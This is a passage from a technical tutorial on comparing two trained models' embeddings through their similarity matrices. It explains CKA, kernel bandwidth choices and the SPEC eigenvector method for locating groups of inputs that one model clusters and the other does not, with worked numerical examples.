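# How to find the groups of inputs that two trained models represent differently

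## What it means for two models to group the same inputs differently

A neural network converts each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a list of numbers called an embedding. The word also refers to the model that produces the list. Training tends to give related inputs similar embeddings, but which inputs count as related depends on the architecture, the training data and the training objective. Two models can therefore arrange the same data differently while scoring equally well on a test.

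Jalali, Dibaei Nia and Farnia (2025), in *Towards an Explainable Comparison and Alignment of Feature Embeddings*, point out that researchers have mostly compared embeddings by downstream scores, such as classification accuracy on the photograph collection ImageNet. These scores don't measure how each model groups the data. In their example, one embedding might cluster dog photographs by breed and another by colour or size. Both might be equally good at telling dogs from cats.

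Two models can produce matching outputs and still have quite different representations. *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), distinguishes functional similarity, which concerns models' outputs, from representational similarity, which concerns their internal activations. If two models' outputs differ, their representations must also differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer explains the whole difference.

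### From embeddings to similarity matrices

Suppose someone passes the same n inputs, the reference set, through two models A and B, and each model produces a list of numbers for each input. A's list for an input can't be compared number by number with B's list for the same input. The lists may have different lengths, such as 512 numbers from A and 768 from B. Even when the lengths match, the order of the neurons in a network is arbitrary, so the 17th number in A has no reason to correspond to the 17th in B.

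Rotation causes the same problem. A model with two-number embeddings might place one image at (0.8, 0.6) and another at (0.6, 0.8). Rotating the space by a quarter turn moves them to (−0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). Each image's new embedding is at right angles to its old one, so a coordinate-by-coordinate comparison would show no similarity, even though the distance between the two images is unchanged.

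What survives the rotation is the relation between inputs inside one model, so that is the thing to compare. A common measure of this relation is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings u and v:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

It equals 1 when the embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In the example above it is 0.96 both before and after the turn. The other usual choice is the Gaussian kernel, which works from distance:

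$$k(u,v) = \exp\left(-\frac{\|u-v\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The bandwidth σ sets the scale. Two inputs a distance σ apart get a similarity of about 0.61, and at 3σ the value has dropped to about 0.01, which for most purposes means unrelated. (A kernel is any similarity function that equals an inner product between some set of feature vectors. Cosine similarity is one too.)

The similarities between every pair of n inputs form an n by n table, called the similarity matrix or kernel matrix. K_A denotes model A's matrix and K_B denotes model B's. Both matrices are the same size however long the embeddings are, and the entry in row 2, column 5 of each is the similarity between the same two inputs. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) bases its method on this step, first measuring similarities between examples within each network and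 then comparing the two sets of similarities.

Some harmless changes to a model's representation still alter its similarity matrix. Stretching only one coordinate changes the cosines, even though a later linear layer could undo the stretch. Kornblith and colleagues defend keeping this sensitivity on the grounds that network training itself depends on the scale of different directions. As a result, two matrices can differ because of scale alone.

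### A six-image example

Let the reference set be six images. Model A places images 1 to 3 together and images 4 to 6 together, with the two trios far apart. Model B places 4 to 6 together and scatters the other three. With similarities idealised to 1 and 0, the matrices are:

$$K_A = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&1&0&0&0\\ 1&1&1&0&0&0\\ 1&1&1&0&0&0\\ 0&0&0&1&1&1\\ 0&0&0&1&1&1\\ 0&0&0&1&1&1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad K_B = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0&0&0&0\\ 0&1&0&0&0&0\\ 0&0&1&0&0&0\\ 0&0&0&1&1&1\\ 0&0&0&1&1&1\\ 0&0&0&1&1&1 \end{pmatrix}$$

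A cluster shows up as a square block of high values on the diagonal. K_A has two such blocks and K_B has one. The blocks are visible here only because images in the same cluster are listed next to each other. In a real reference set, the members of a cluster may be scattered across thousands of rows. *The Hidden Convexity of Spectral Clustering* (2014) describes spectral clustering as searching for a reordering that brings a similarity matrix close to this block form.

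The tool for that search is the eigenvector. An eigenvector of K is a list v of n weights, one per input, that multiplication by K only rescales: Kv = λv, where the number λ is the eigenvalue. To see why such a list describes a cluster, fix the length of v at 1 and consider

$$v^\top K v = \sum_{i,j} v_i\, v_j\, K_{ij}$$

This sum is large when the weight is on inputs that are all similar to one another. Its maximum is the largest eigenvalue, which it reaches when the weights are the entries of the matching eigenvector. For K_B that eigenvector is (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1)/√3, which gives equal weight to images 4 to 6 and none to the others. With real similarities the weights are graded, so the eigenvector shows degrees of membership, with large entries for core members and small ones for doubtful cases.

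Two older techniques rely on this. Kernel principal component analysis (kernel PCA) uses the eigenvectors of the kernel matrix to find the main axes along which data vary. Spectral clustering uses eigenvectors of the similarity matrix, or of a matrix derived from it, to split the data into groups. The simplest version that *Data spectroscopy* (Shi, Belkin and Yu, 2008) describes splits the data into two groups, according to whether each point's entry in the top eigenvector is above or below a threshold.

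Reading groups from the top eigenvectors has known faults. K_A has two blocks of equal strength, so its top two eigenvalues tie, and the software may return any perpendicular pair of mixtures of the two blocks' eigenvectors. It could return one vector for images 1 to 3 and one for images 4 to 6, or, just as correctly, (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1)/√6 and (1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1)/√6, the first of which looks like a single group of six. *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (2007) adds that the two largest eigenvalues may both belong to one block, in which case both top eigenvectors correspond to that block and another block does not appear. It therefore discourages clustering with the raw similarity matrix and recommends a related matrix, the graph Laplacian. Shi and colleagues found the same failure when clusters differ in size or shape. So a cluster's absence from the top few eigenvectors is weak evidence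 that the model lacks it.

### Why one similarity score is not enough

Most work on comparing representations boils the two matrices down to a single number. The survey by Klabunde and colleagues covers more than 50 measures of model similarity, of outputs as well as representations. A widely used one is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues brought to the comparison of neural networks:

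$$\mathrm{CKA}(K_A,K_B) = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(K_A H K_B H)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(K_A H K_A H)\;\mathrm{tr}(K_B H K_B H)}}, \qquad H = I - \tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$$

Here tr is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries), I is the identity matrix and **1** is a column of n ones. Multiplying a matrix by H on both sides centres it, so that every row and column sums to zero. *The Confidence Score* (2026) explains that without this step the average level of similarity would distort the result, because two matrices full of large positive values look alike whatever their structure. The formula gives the cosine of the angle between the two centred matrices, each treated as one long vector, and ranges from 0 to 1.

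For the six images, the numerator is 6 and the denominator is 3 × √6, or about 7.35, which gives a CKA of 0.82. If we replace B with a model that keeps images 1 to 3 together and scatters 4 to 6, the score is still 0.82, even though the disagreement is now in the other half of the data. Swapping A and B also leaves the score unchanged, because the formula is symmetric. The numerator is a sum over all pairs of inputs, so we can't tell from the score which pairs lowered it.

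A single score can hide disagreement about a small group of inputs, especially in a large dataset. Suppose A sorts 1,000 inputs into a hundred tight groups of ten, and B does the same except that it scatters one group completely. The formula gives 0.996, so a reader would reasonably conclude that the models agree, even though they disagree completely about the ten inputs in that group.

CKA is still a reasonable measure of overall resemblance. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten networks of identical design from different random starting points and tried to match each layer to its counterpart in another network by picking the most similar one. Linear CKA found the right layer 99.3% of the time, against 45.4% for linear regression. But the score can be misleadingly high or low. When features outnumber inputs, standard CKA drifts towards 1 even for unrelated representations, and *The Truth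 Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports cases where adding random noise raised the score. A debiased version corrects for this. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that two networks can compute the same function and still have a linear CKA close to zero, for instance because one of them has many duplicate features.

There is no general ground truth for checking similarity scores, so Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) constructed one for particular cases in *ReSi*. Their benchmark evaluates 24 similarity measures with six tests, on 14 network architectures and seven datasets of graphs, text and images. Two tests check whether the scores track differences in the models' accuracy or in their individual predictions. Three more use groups of models with deliberately different training, such as training on randomised labels, and check whether a measure rates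 models from the same group as more alike than models from different groups. The last test checks whether layers further apart in a network score as less similar.

No measure was best in every setting. CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs. One of the three training tests added shortcuts, artificial features that give away the correct label, to the training data to varying degrees. On this test, CKA separated the groups perfectly for an image network (1.00 out of 1) but badly for the language model BERT (0.38), which makes the score hard to rely on for detecting a model that uses the wrong cue.

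Even a measure with a perfect score on ReSi would only rank pairs of models by similarity. The survey notes that neighbour-based measures compute a value for every input before averaging, and that one can inspect those values directly. Doing so would flag images 1, 2 and 3 as inputs whose neighbours differ between the models, but it would not show that the three form a group in A, which is the fact a person would want to interpret.

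### The task

The aim is to find difference groups, which are subsets of the reference set that are tight in A and loose in B. *KODA* (Wu, Jalali and Farnia, 2026) calls this contrastive embedding clustering and distinguishes it from measuring a global discrepancy, because the goal is to locate the disagreement. The example has exactly one difference group of three images, images 1 to 3.

Jalali and colleagues turn the idea into two conditions on a candidate set of inputs. In A, the similarities between the set and everything outside it must be close to zero. In B, the block of similarities within the set, divided by n, must have a small largest eigenvalue, which means that B does not group the members together. Images 1 to 3 meet the first condition exactly. For the second, their largest eigenvalue is 1/6 in B, compared with 3/6 for the same block in A.

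These conditions require separation in A, but they don't require the members to be close together. A single strange photograph that A places far from all the others would also meet both conditions when n is large. A usable definition must therefore also require that the members be highly similar to one another in A and that there be enough of them to count as a group.

The result depends on the direction of the search. Searching the six images for groups that are tight in B and loose in A returns nothing, because the only block in K_B is also a block in K_A. A full comparison has to search in both directions, since an empty result in one is little evidence about the other.

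The direction of the difference also doesn't show which model is better. *Representational Difference Explanations* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) compares two stages of one small network trained on handwritten 3s, 5s and 8s, an early stage with 94% accuracy and the final stage with 98%. It looks for groups of images that the early stage placed close together and the final stage did not. Here the weaker model forms the groups, and they may contain images it had not yet learned to tell apart.

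That comparison is typical of someone who has updated a model and wants to know what changed besides the score. Kondapaneni and colleagues also compared CLIP, a model trained on images with their captions, with a copy trained further on wildlife photographs. People choosing between models also need to know more than the score. Two models may retrieve images equally accurately while one of them, as Wu and colleagues suggest, picks up rare concepts that the other blurs, and this matters to someone whose data consist largely of those concepts. For someone debugging a model, a difference group is a short list of inputs to look at, while a low CKA doesn't show which inputs to inspect. The groups can also be used in training. *Representational Difference Distillation* (2026) trains one model to imitate another and periodically repeats this kind of comparison to pick out the examples on which the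 two still differ.

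## Choosing the inputs and making the two similarity scales comparable

Any method for finding difference groups first requires choosing the inputs, the layer to read in each model and how to turn embeddings into similarities. A poor choice can produce difference groups between two models with identical geometry, or hide a real group.

### The reference set

A comparison can only find groups whose members are in the reference set. Jalali and colleagues pasted words onto photographs from ten ImageNet classes. CLIP grouped the edited images by the pasted word, while DINOv2, an image model trained without captions, grouped them by what the photographs showed. Photographs without writing could not have revealed this difference. Both models must also accept the same inputs, and Wu and colleagues list the need for a shared reference set as a limitation of their method.

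A group may be present but make up too small a share of the inputs to stand out. When every input has similarity 1 with itself, the eigenvalues of K/n add up to 1, as Ospanov, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards a Scalable Reference-Free Evaluation of Generative Models*. If m inputs are nearly identical to one another and unlike everything else, they produce an eigenvalue of about m/n. For fifty such photographs, that is about 0.05 in a set of 1,000 and 0.0005 in a set of 100,000. Adding other kinds of data therefore pushes a rare group down the list, even though neither model has changed.

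One remedy for rare groups is to use a narrow set of inputs. Kondapaneni and colleagues compared two models on 1,500 ImageNet photographs, 500 each of gibbons, siamangs and spider monkeys, which are easy to confuse. In this set, a group of 50 tan-coloured gibbons is no longer rare. With a narrow set, however, the search covers only differences someone already suspected, and the size of a group no longer indicates how common it is in practice.

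The number of inputs needed depends on their purpose. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik et al., 2024) found that a diverse subset of 10,000 images gives an accurate estimate of linear CKA for a dataset the size of ImageNet. But a concept that occurs once in a thousand images would have only about ten members in that subset, which is probably too few to find it reliably. Memory also limits how many inputs can be used, since a similarity matrix for 10,000 inputs already has 100 million entries.

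Results from one kind of data may not carry over to another. Ciernik and colleagues computed the CKA between pairs drawn from 64 vision models on 23 datasets, and checked whether pairs that were relatively similar on one dataset were also relatively similar on others. This depended mostly on the training objective, and little on architecture or model size. Self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels or captions, kept their relative similarities best. Classifiers trained on labels and models trained on captions were less consistent. So if two classifiers represent animal photographs similarly, that is weak evidence that they represent satellite images similarly.

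### Layer and pooling

A network produces a representation at every layer, so "the embedding" depends on which layer is chosen. Ciernik and colleagues typically used the penultimate layer of supervised classifiers, the average pooling layer of self-supervised models and the image encoder output of image-text models. These choices are sensible because other systems would take features from roughly the same points, but they mean that a comparison across model families compares different kinds of layer. A difference group might therefore come from the layer rather than the model. Repeating the comparison with a neighbouring layer of B tests this with little extra compute.

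Pooling raises a similar problem. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and produces a list of numbers for each patch, and pooling combines these into one list for the whole image. Averaging them can dilute a small object that occupies two patches out of 200. Many models also have a separate summary vector, which may preserve that object. If A uses the summary vector and B uses the average, images that share a small object could form a group in A alone. Differences in image preparation can also make a group appear in only one model, for instance if one model's standard crop cuts off the edge of the picture.

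### When one model's distances are larger

Suppose B is a copy of A with every distance doubled, so both models group the inputs in the same way. With a Gaussian kernel and σ = 1 for both models, a pair at distance 1 in A has similarity exp(−1/2) = 0.61, but the same pair is at distance 2 in B and has similarity exp(−2) = 0.14. Every moderately tight group in A therefore looks loose in B. Setting σ = 2 for B raises the pair's similarity to exp(−4/8) = 0.61 and removes the difference for every pair.

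The scales of real embeddings differ by much more than a factor of two. Ospanov and colleagues tuned σ for each dataset and embedding, and used 25 for DINOv2 on ImageNet but 0.9 for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. The OpenAI embeddings have length 1, so no two of them can be more than 2 apart. At σ = 25, every pair would have a similarity of at least 0.997, so the whole dataset would look like one group.

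An unsuitable bandwidth σ causes problems even with a single model. *On the Consistency of Spectral Clustering under Generalized Gaussian Mixture Models* (2026) shows that a very small σ makes the kernel matrix sensitive to small changes in the data. When σ is too large, similarities between clusters are almost indistinguishable from similarities within them.

*Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (2026) considers two quick rules for setting σ. One uses the square root of the embedding's dimension. This doesn't help with the doubled copy, because A and B have the same number of dimensions and would get the same σ. The other uses the median distance between inputs, which works for the doubled copy because the median doubles when the distances do.

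The median rule has a different weakness. It gives a typical pair of inputs a similarity of 0.61, which leaves little room for a tight group to stand out. *Finite-Sample Sensitivity of Kernel Metrics for Generative Evaluation* (2026) measured the effect in a related problem, where a Gaussian kernel test is used to distinguish two collections of data within one embedding. With the median bandwidth, the test detected a shift in the average embedding in 20 out of 20 draws, but it detected a rotation of matched size in only 1, 4 and 0 out of 20 draws in three embeddings of music and sound. A kernel this wide mostly captures the overall location of the data, while difference groups usually depend on finer structure.

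### Matching the leading eigenvalues

Jalali and colleagues instead choose the two bandwidths so that the top eigenvalues of the two matrices differ by less than 0.01. Wu and colleagues use the same strategy so that neither embedding dominates the comparison merely because of its scale.

The rule works because the top eigenvalue of K/n rises steadily with σ. At a tiny σ, every input is similar only to itself, and all n eigenvalues equal 1/n. At a huge σ, every similarity is close to 1, and the top eigenvalue approaches 1. One can therefore fix σ for A and adjust σ for B until the two top eigenvalues match. For the doubled copy, they match when B's σ is twice A's, as it should be. The rule doesn't determine how wide both kernels should be, since every σ for A has a matching σ for B.

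Matching the top eigenvalue also does not guarantee that the rest of the spectrum matches. For example, suppose A sorts 1,000 inputs into ten tight, well-separated groups of 100, so that its top eigenvalue is 0.1. B has the same distances within groups but merges two of them into one group of 200, which gives it a top eigenvalue of 0.2 at the same σ. If A's σ stays fixed, matching the top eigenvalues requires shrinking B's σ until similarities within its groups fall to about 0.5. The eight groups that both models arrange identically then have internal similarities of 1 in A and 0.5 in B, so all eight look like difference groups, even though the merger is the only real difference.

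Printing the first twenty or so eigenvalues of both matrices side by side would show this. A would have ten eigenvalues near 0.1, while B would have one near 0.1 and eight near 0.05. The choice of tolerance also matters, because a perfectly tight group of 1% of the inputs would have an eigenvalue of only 0.01. In the set of 15,000 animal faces that Jalali and colleagues used, that group would contain 150 images.

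### Cosine similarity and centring

Cosine similarity needs no bandwidth and doesn't change when all of a model's embeddings are multiplied by two, but it can change when the same vector is added to all of them. For example, the embeddings (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) have a cosine of 0. If a model adds 3 to the third coordinate of every embedding, these two become (1, 0, 3) and (0, 1, 3). Their inner product is 9 and each has length √10, so their cosine is 9/10 = 0.9. The distance between them is still √2, so a Gaussian kernel would give them the same similarity as before.

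An offset in B can hide a difference group. If the cosine between any two images in a set is 1 in A and would be 0 in B without the offset, the gap between the models should be 1, but the offset reduces it to 0.1. An offset in A instead makes the entire reference set look like images that A groups together and B doesn't.

The usual fix is to subtract the reference set's average embedding from each embedding before computing cosines. For 100 embeddings that were at right angles to one another before the offset was added, this lowers the cosine between any two from 0.9 to about −0.01. Centring the cosine matrix afterwards, by multiplying it on both sides by the centring matrix H as CKA does, also removes the shared level of 0.9, but it leaves the differences between cosines at a tenth of their proper size. This happens because the offset has already inflated the embedding lengths that the cosine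 divides by.

When one kind of input dominates, centring makes inputs of that kind look less similar to each other. If 900 of 1,000 photographs show dogs, the average embedding lies close to the dog embeddings, and subtracting it leaves them with short vectors in which small individual differences have a large effect on the cosine. In a simple example, the dogs share one direction, the other images share a second direction at right angles to it, and each image has a little independent noise. Centring then lowers the cosine between two dogs from 0.99 to 0.67, while the cosine between two of the other images stays at 0.99. If a large group breaks up after centring, the breakup may be an artefact of this kind.

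Even with careful scaling, the Gaussian and cosine kernels measure somewhat different kinds of similarity. Wu and colleagues compared CLIP with OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of it, using each kernel and got different groups. They attribute this to the Gaussian kernel mainly reflecting local neighbourhoods and the cosine kernel mainly reflecting angles. Neither set of groups is obviously the correct one.

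### Replacing distances with ranks

Another way to avoid the problem of scale is to keep only the order of the distances. For each input, Kondapaneni and colleagues rank all the others by distance, so the nearest neighbour gets rank 1 whether it is 0.3 or 30 away. Doubling every distance doesn't change the ranks, nor does any other change that preserves the order, and there is no bandwidth to tune.

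They also tried two alternatives that keep the sizes of the distances. One divides each model's distances by its largest distance, so a single outlier can set the scale for the rest. In a test with handwritten digits, they compared a normal network with one trained to label 5s as 3s, and looked for groups that only the normal network formed. Using ranks produced three clean groups of 3s, while dividing by the largest distance produced one group of 3s and two groups unrelated to the known difference. The other alternative divides by the distance to each input's seventh neighbour. When they used it to score difference groups, every method scored nearly perfectly in one direction of the comparison and poorly in the other, so they concluded that it doesn't make distances comparable across models.

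Ranks lose information about density. Even a photograph that is far from everything else has a nearest neighbour, so ten isolated images can be one another's closest neighbours and get the same low ranks as ten near-duplicates. Someone who uses ranks should therefore check the original distances in A before calling a group tight.

### Similarity that comes from the inputs themselves

Two photographs with almost identical pixels will probably have similar embeddings in any network, trained or not. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) treat this as a confounder in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*. They compared the first layers of two image networks with heavily randomised weights and got a CKA of 0.99. A trained network and a version of it fine-tuned on new images scored only 0.95, although those two do share features.

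Their correction computes a third similarity matrix, K₀, from the raw inputs and subtracts as much of it as a linear regression can explain:

$$\tilde K_A = K_A - \hat\alpha_A K_0, \qquad \hat\alpha_A = \frac{\sum_{i,j} (K_0)_{ij}\,(K_A)_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (K_0)_{ij}^2}$$

Suppose three pairs of images have input similarities of 0.8, 0.4 and 0, and A assigns them similarities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. The coefficient is 0.80/0.80 = 1, so the corrected similarities are 0.1, −0.2 and 0.1. The first pair had by far the highest similarity in A, but nearly all of that similarity was already in the pixels. After the correction, Cui and colleagues' score for the randomised networks fell to 0.43, while the related networks scored 0.72.

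The correction helps mostly in early layers. Cui and colleagues also tested how well each score distinguished pairs of trained networks from pairs of random ones. At the fourth of eight blocks of layers, they identified all the trained pairs with corrected CKA, but none or 28% with ordinary CKA, depending on how they had made the random networks. From the fifth block onwards, they identified at most 4% with the corrected score. The correction also assumes that input similarity has a linear effect. Adding higher powers of input similarity improved the fit very little, with a marginal gain in deeper layers. The corrected matrix can also have negative eigenvalues, in which case it is not a valid kernel matrix. To compute CKA, Cui and colleagues discard the negative part and rescale the rest.

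For finding difference groups, the case for this correction is weaker than for similarity scores. Subtracting one corrected matrix from the other gives

$$\tilde K_A - \tilde K_B = (K_A - K_B) - (\hat\alpha_A - \hat\alpha_B)\,K_0$$

If both models' similarities track similarity in the raw inputs to the same degree, the correction cancels out. It matters only when one model tracks it more closely, and that may be the difference someone wants to find. For example, if A groups all night-time photographs because they are dark and B ignores brightness, the correction would shrink or remove this group, even though the models represent it differently. The correction makes more sense as a second run, to see which groups resemblance in the raw inputs doesn't fully explain.

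### Aligning the models first

Two models can contain the same information and give it different emphasis. If B records leaf colour along an axis a tenth as long as A's, red leaves will form a group in A and not in B. Kondapaneni and colleagues therefore offer an optional step that learns a linear map from one model to the other before comparing them. To test a group that A forms, the map goes on B:

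$$M^* = \arg\min_M \; \bigl[\,1 - \mathrm{CKA}(E_B M,\; E_A)\,\bigr]$$

E_A and E_B are the tables of embeddings, with one row per input, and CKA here uses plain inner products as similarities. The map is trained on a random 70% of the inputs, and the version that scores best on the other 30% is kept. The held-out inputs help guard against overfitting, which is a risk because a map for embeddings of 768 numbers has about 590,000 weights and there are only 1,500 primate photographs.

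Alignment changes what a difference group means. In a comparison on maple trees, CLIP grouped pictures of autumn foliage, but a copy of CLIP trained further on wildlife photographs didn't. After alignment, the comparison no longer selected this group. Kondapaneni and colleagues conclude that both networks can represent autumn foliage, but the wildlife version gives it less priority. The unaligned result is relevant to someone who plans to use the embeddings as they are, for instance to search for similar images, because an image search will use B's own distances. For training a classifier on top of B, the aligned result is more relevant.

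Alignment also has no unique answer. Kondapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that two aligned versions could reach the same loss and lead to different, equally valid explanations. In the six-image example, scattering either trio gave the same CKA with A. If two training runs ended at those two arrangements, they would have the same loss but give opposite difference groups. Training the map several times would show which groups depend on the run and therefore deserve less trust.

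| Choice | What speaks for it | Sign that it went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Broad reference set | Can reveal differences nobody suspected | A concept of interest has only a handful of inputs |
| Narrow set of confusable classes | Gives small groups more weight | The groups disappear among ordinary data |
| Gaussian kernel with matched top eigenvalues | Removes a uniform difference in scale | Most of A's groups appear as differences, and the later eigenvalues don't match |
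| Cosine similarity after centring | Needs no bandwidth and removes a shared offset | The most common kind of input breaks up |
| Neighbour ranks | Need no bandwidth and ignore scale | The members of a group are far apart in A |
| Correction for input similarity | Removes resemblance already present in the raw data, mainly in early layers | A real difference in sensitivity to colour or brightness vanishes |
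| Linear alignment | Removes differences of emphasis | The groups change when the map is retrained |

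## Subtracting one model's similarity matrix from the other's

Once the two similarity matrices are on comparable scales, the simplest way to find where they disagree is to subtract one from the other. Jalali and colleagues presented a method built on this idea at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, under the name Spectral Pairwise Embedding Comparison (SPEC). It starts from the kernel difference matrix:

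$$\Lambda = \frac{1}{n}\,(K_A - K_B)$$

An entry of Λ is positive where A finds two inputs more similar than B does, and negative where B finds them more similar. The diagonal is zero, because both models give every input a similarity of 1 with itself. A group that A holds together and B scatters therefore appears in Λ as a block of positive entries, which eigenvectors can find in the same way as they find a cluster in a single matrix. For any direction v,

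$$v^\top \Lambda v = \frac{v^\top K_A v}{n} - \frac{v^\top K_B v}{n}$$

The top eigenvector makes this difference as large as possible. The inputs with the largest entries in that eigenvector form a candidate group. The next eigenvector gives the next candidate.

### The six images solved

In the six-image example, subtracting removes the block for images 4 to 6, which both models hold together:

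$$\Lambda = \frac{1}{6}\begin{pmatrix} Q & 0\\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0&1&1\\ 1&0&1\\ 1&1&0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The block Q covers images 1 to 3, and each 0 in Λ stands for a 3 by 3 block of zeros. Multiplying Λ by the vector (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0)/√3 scales it by 2/6, so 1/3 is an eigenvalue. Its eigenvector puts equal weight on images 1 to 3, which are the difference group. A contributes 3/6 to this eigenvalue and B subtracts 1/6. B's 1/6 comes only from each image's similarity with itself. The other eigenvalues are −1/6, which occurs twice, and 0, which occurs three times. All six eigenvalues add up to zero because the diagonal of Λ is zero.

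Subtraction also breaks the tie between the two trios at the top of K_A, because the trio that both models form has gone.

### The trap in the reverse direction

To search for groups that B forms and A doesn't, we swap the models. This only changes the sign of Λ, so the eigenvalues become 1/6 twice, 0 three times and −1/3. B has no group that A lacks, but the top eigenvalue is positive and could be mistaken for evidence of one.

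The eigenvectors for 1/6 are zero on images 4 to 6 and add up to zero on images 1 to 3, so their signs are mixed. Two examples are (1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0)/√2 and (1, 1, −2, 0, 0, 0)/√6. Images 1 and 2 are identical in A, so weights of +1 and −1 on them cancel in A, but not in B, where the two images are unrelated. The eigenvector therefore marks a difference between the images in B. Ignoring the signs in (1, 1, −2, 0, 0, 0)/√6 would wrongly group images 1 to 3 in B, and taking only the positive entries would wrongly group images 1 and 2, whose similarity in B is 0.

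If B completely scatters a group of m inputs, the reverse search returns m − 1 eigenvalues of only 1/n each, so this false alarm is weak in a large reference set. The problem is more serious when B splits a group instead of scattering it. Suppose 200 of 1,000 photographs show cats, A holds all 200 together, and B separates them into 100 black cats and 100 white ones. For A minus B, the top eigenvalue is 0.1 and all 200 cats have equal weight. For B minus A, the top eigenvalue is also 0.1, but the black cats have positive weight and the white ones negative. The black cats are not a difference group, because A also holds them tightly as part of its larger group, though it may be useful to know that B separates them from the white ones.

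Checking for this takes two steps. The first is to look at the signs of all the large entries, keeping in mind that software may return an eigenvector with every sign flipped. The second is to compute the average similarity among the selected inputs in both original matrices. For a real difference group, the average is high in the model that should form the group and low in the other.

### What the eigenvalue measures

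If A gives m inputs identical representations, far from all others, and B scatters them completely, the eigenvalue is (m − 1)/n, which is close to the group's share of the reference set. Jalali and colleagues interpret eigenvalues roughly this way, as differences in a cluster's frequency between the two embeddings. A single photograph that A places far from everything else gets an eigenvalue of 0, so the method does not detect isolated inputs.

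When the models partly disagree about a group, the eigenvalue depends on both the group's size and the strength of the disagreement. Among 10,000 inputs, a tight group of 200 in A that B scatters completely gets an eigenvalue of 0.02. A different group of 2,000 inputs, whose similarities are 1 in A and 0.9 in B, also gets 0.02. The two groups rank equally, even though both models clearly form the larger one. Wu and colleagues raise this as a general objection to SPEC. Plain subtraction doesn't require B to group the inputs weakly, so an eigenvector may reflect structure that both models have, or combine several effects. Checking the average similarities in B identifies such cases, but they still take up places near the top of the list.

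Jalali and colleagues also turn the eigenvalues into a single measure of how different two models are:

$$\text{SPEC-diff}(A,B) = \max_i |\lambda_i(\Lambda)|$$

The score for the six images is 1/3. The absolute value makes the score the same whichever matrix is subtracted from the other. A score of zero means the two similarity matrices are identical, as they are when one embedding is a rotation of the other.

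Like CKA, SPEC-diff can miss small groups. In the earlier example where B scatters one of a hundred groups of ten and CKA is 0.996, SPEC-diff is 9/1,000, or 0.009, which is also close to perfect agreement. But the small score is less of a problem here because it comes with an eigenvector that puts equal weight on exactly the ten scattered inputs. Jalali and colleagues also use SPEC-diff in a method called SPEC-align, as a training penalty that pulls one model's groups towards another's.

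The paper also mentions summing the squares of all the eigenvalues, which gives the average squared difference between the two models' similarities over all pairs. This sum is easier to estimate from small batches of data than SPEC-diff. It also counts widespread small disagreements, whereas SPEC-diff depends only on the eigenvalue with the largest magnitude.

### When the large entries belong to the group

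On real data, the eigenvector gives some weight to inputs outside the group. Jalali and colleagues prove a limit on that weight. Let I be the group and Iᶜ the rest of the reference set, which we can call the outsiders. The two conditions from the first section, separation in A and weak grouping in B, are in symbols:

$$\left\|\tfrac{1}{n}K_A[I,I^c]\right\|_F \le \varepsilon_1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \left\|\tfrac{1}{n}K_B[I,I]\right\|_2 \le \varepsilon_2$$

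K_A[I, Iᶜ] is the part of A's matrix with rows for inputs in the group and columns for inputs outside it. The norm marked F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and the norm marked 2 is the largest eigenvalue.

Now take an eigenvector v of Λ whose eigenvalue exceeds the largest eigenvalue of the outsiders' own block, Λ[Iᶜ, Iᶜ], by at least γ. The corollary is that the outsiders' part of v has length at most

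$$\|v[I^c]\|_2 \le \frac{2\sqrt{\varepsilon_1^2+\varepsilon_2}}{\gamma}$$

The proof shows that Λ is nearly block-diagonal, meaning that the entries linking members to outsiders are close to zero. A's contribution to those entries is small by the first condition. B's contribution is also small because members that are unrelated to one another under B can't all be similar to the same outsider, just as a unit vector can't point along several perpendicular axes at once. The eigenvectors of an exactly block-diagonal matrix can be chosen so that each is nonzero on only one block. Since Λ is close to such a matrix, if v has an eigenvalue too large for the outsiders' block to produce, most of its weight must be on the group.

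As a worked case, take 10,000 inputs with a group of 5%, or 500 inputs. A holds it perfectly tightly and apart from the rest, so ε₁ = 0. B scatters it completely, so the members' block in K_B/n has 1/10,000 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and ε₂ = 0.0001. If the models agree about all the outsiders, then γ = 499/10,000, or about 0.05. The bound is

$$\frac{2\sqrt{0.0001}}{0.05} = \frac{0.02}{0.05} = 0.4$$

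Since v has length 1, the outsiders can hold at most 0.4² = 16% of its squared weight. If this weight were spread evenly over 9,500 outsiders, each would have an entry of about 0.004, against 0.04 for each member, and sorting would separate the two groups cleanly. But the bound also allows a single outsider to have an entry of 0.4 and come first in the list.

The bound quickly becomes useless in less favourable cases. For the six images, ε₁ = 0, ε₂ = 1/6 and γ = 1/3, which gives 2√(1/6) ÷ (1/3), or about 2.4. No part of a list of length 1 can be longer than 1, so this bound is uninformative, although the true weight on the outsiders is zero. A group containing 1% of the 10,000 inputs gives a bound of about 2. Partial disagreement also makes the bound useless. If B leaves similarities of 0.1 instead of 0 between the 500 members, the bound rises from 0.4 to about 3.2.

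The corollary also requires that the outsiders don't contain a stronger difference group. If they contain an equally strong one, γ is 0 and the bound doesn't apply, so the eigenvectors may mix the two groups. If I is defined to include both groups, the result limits the weight outside their union but doesn't separate them. The theorem is best understood as explaining why the method works when a group is large and the disagreement is strong. It can't certify a group found in real data, where the bound will usually exceed 1.

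### The search problem behind the method

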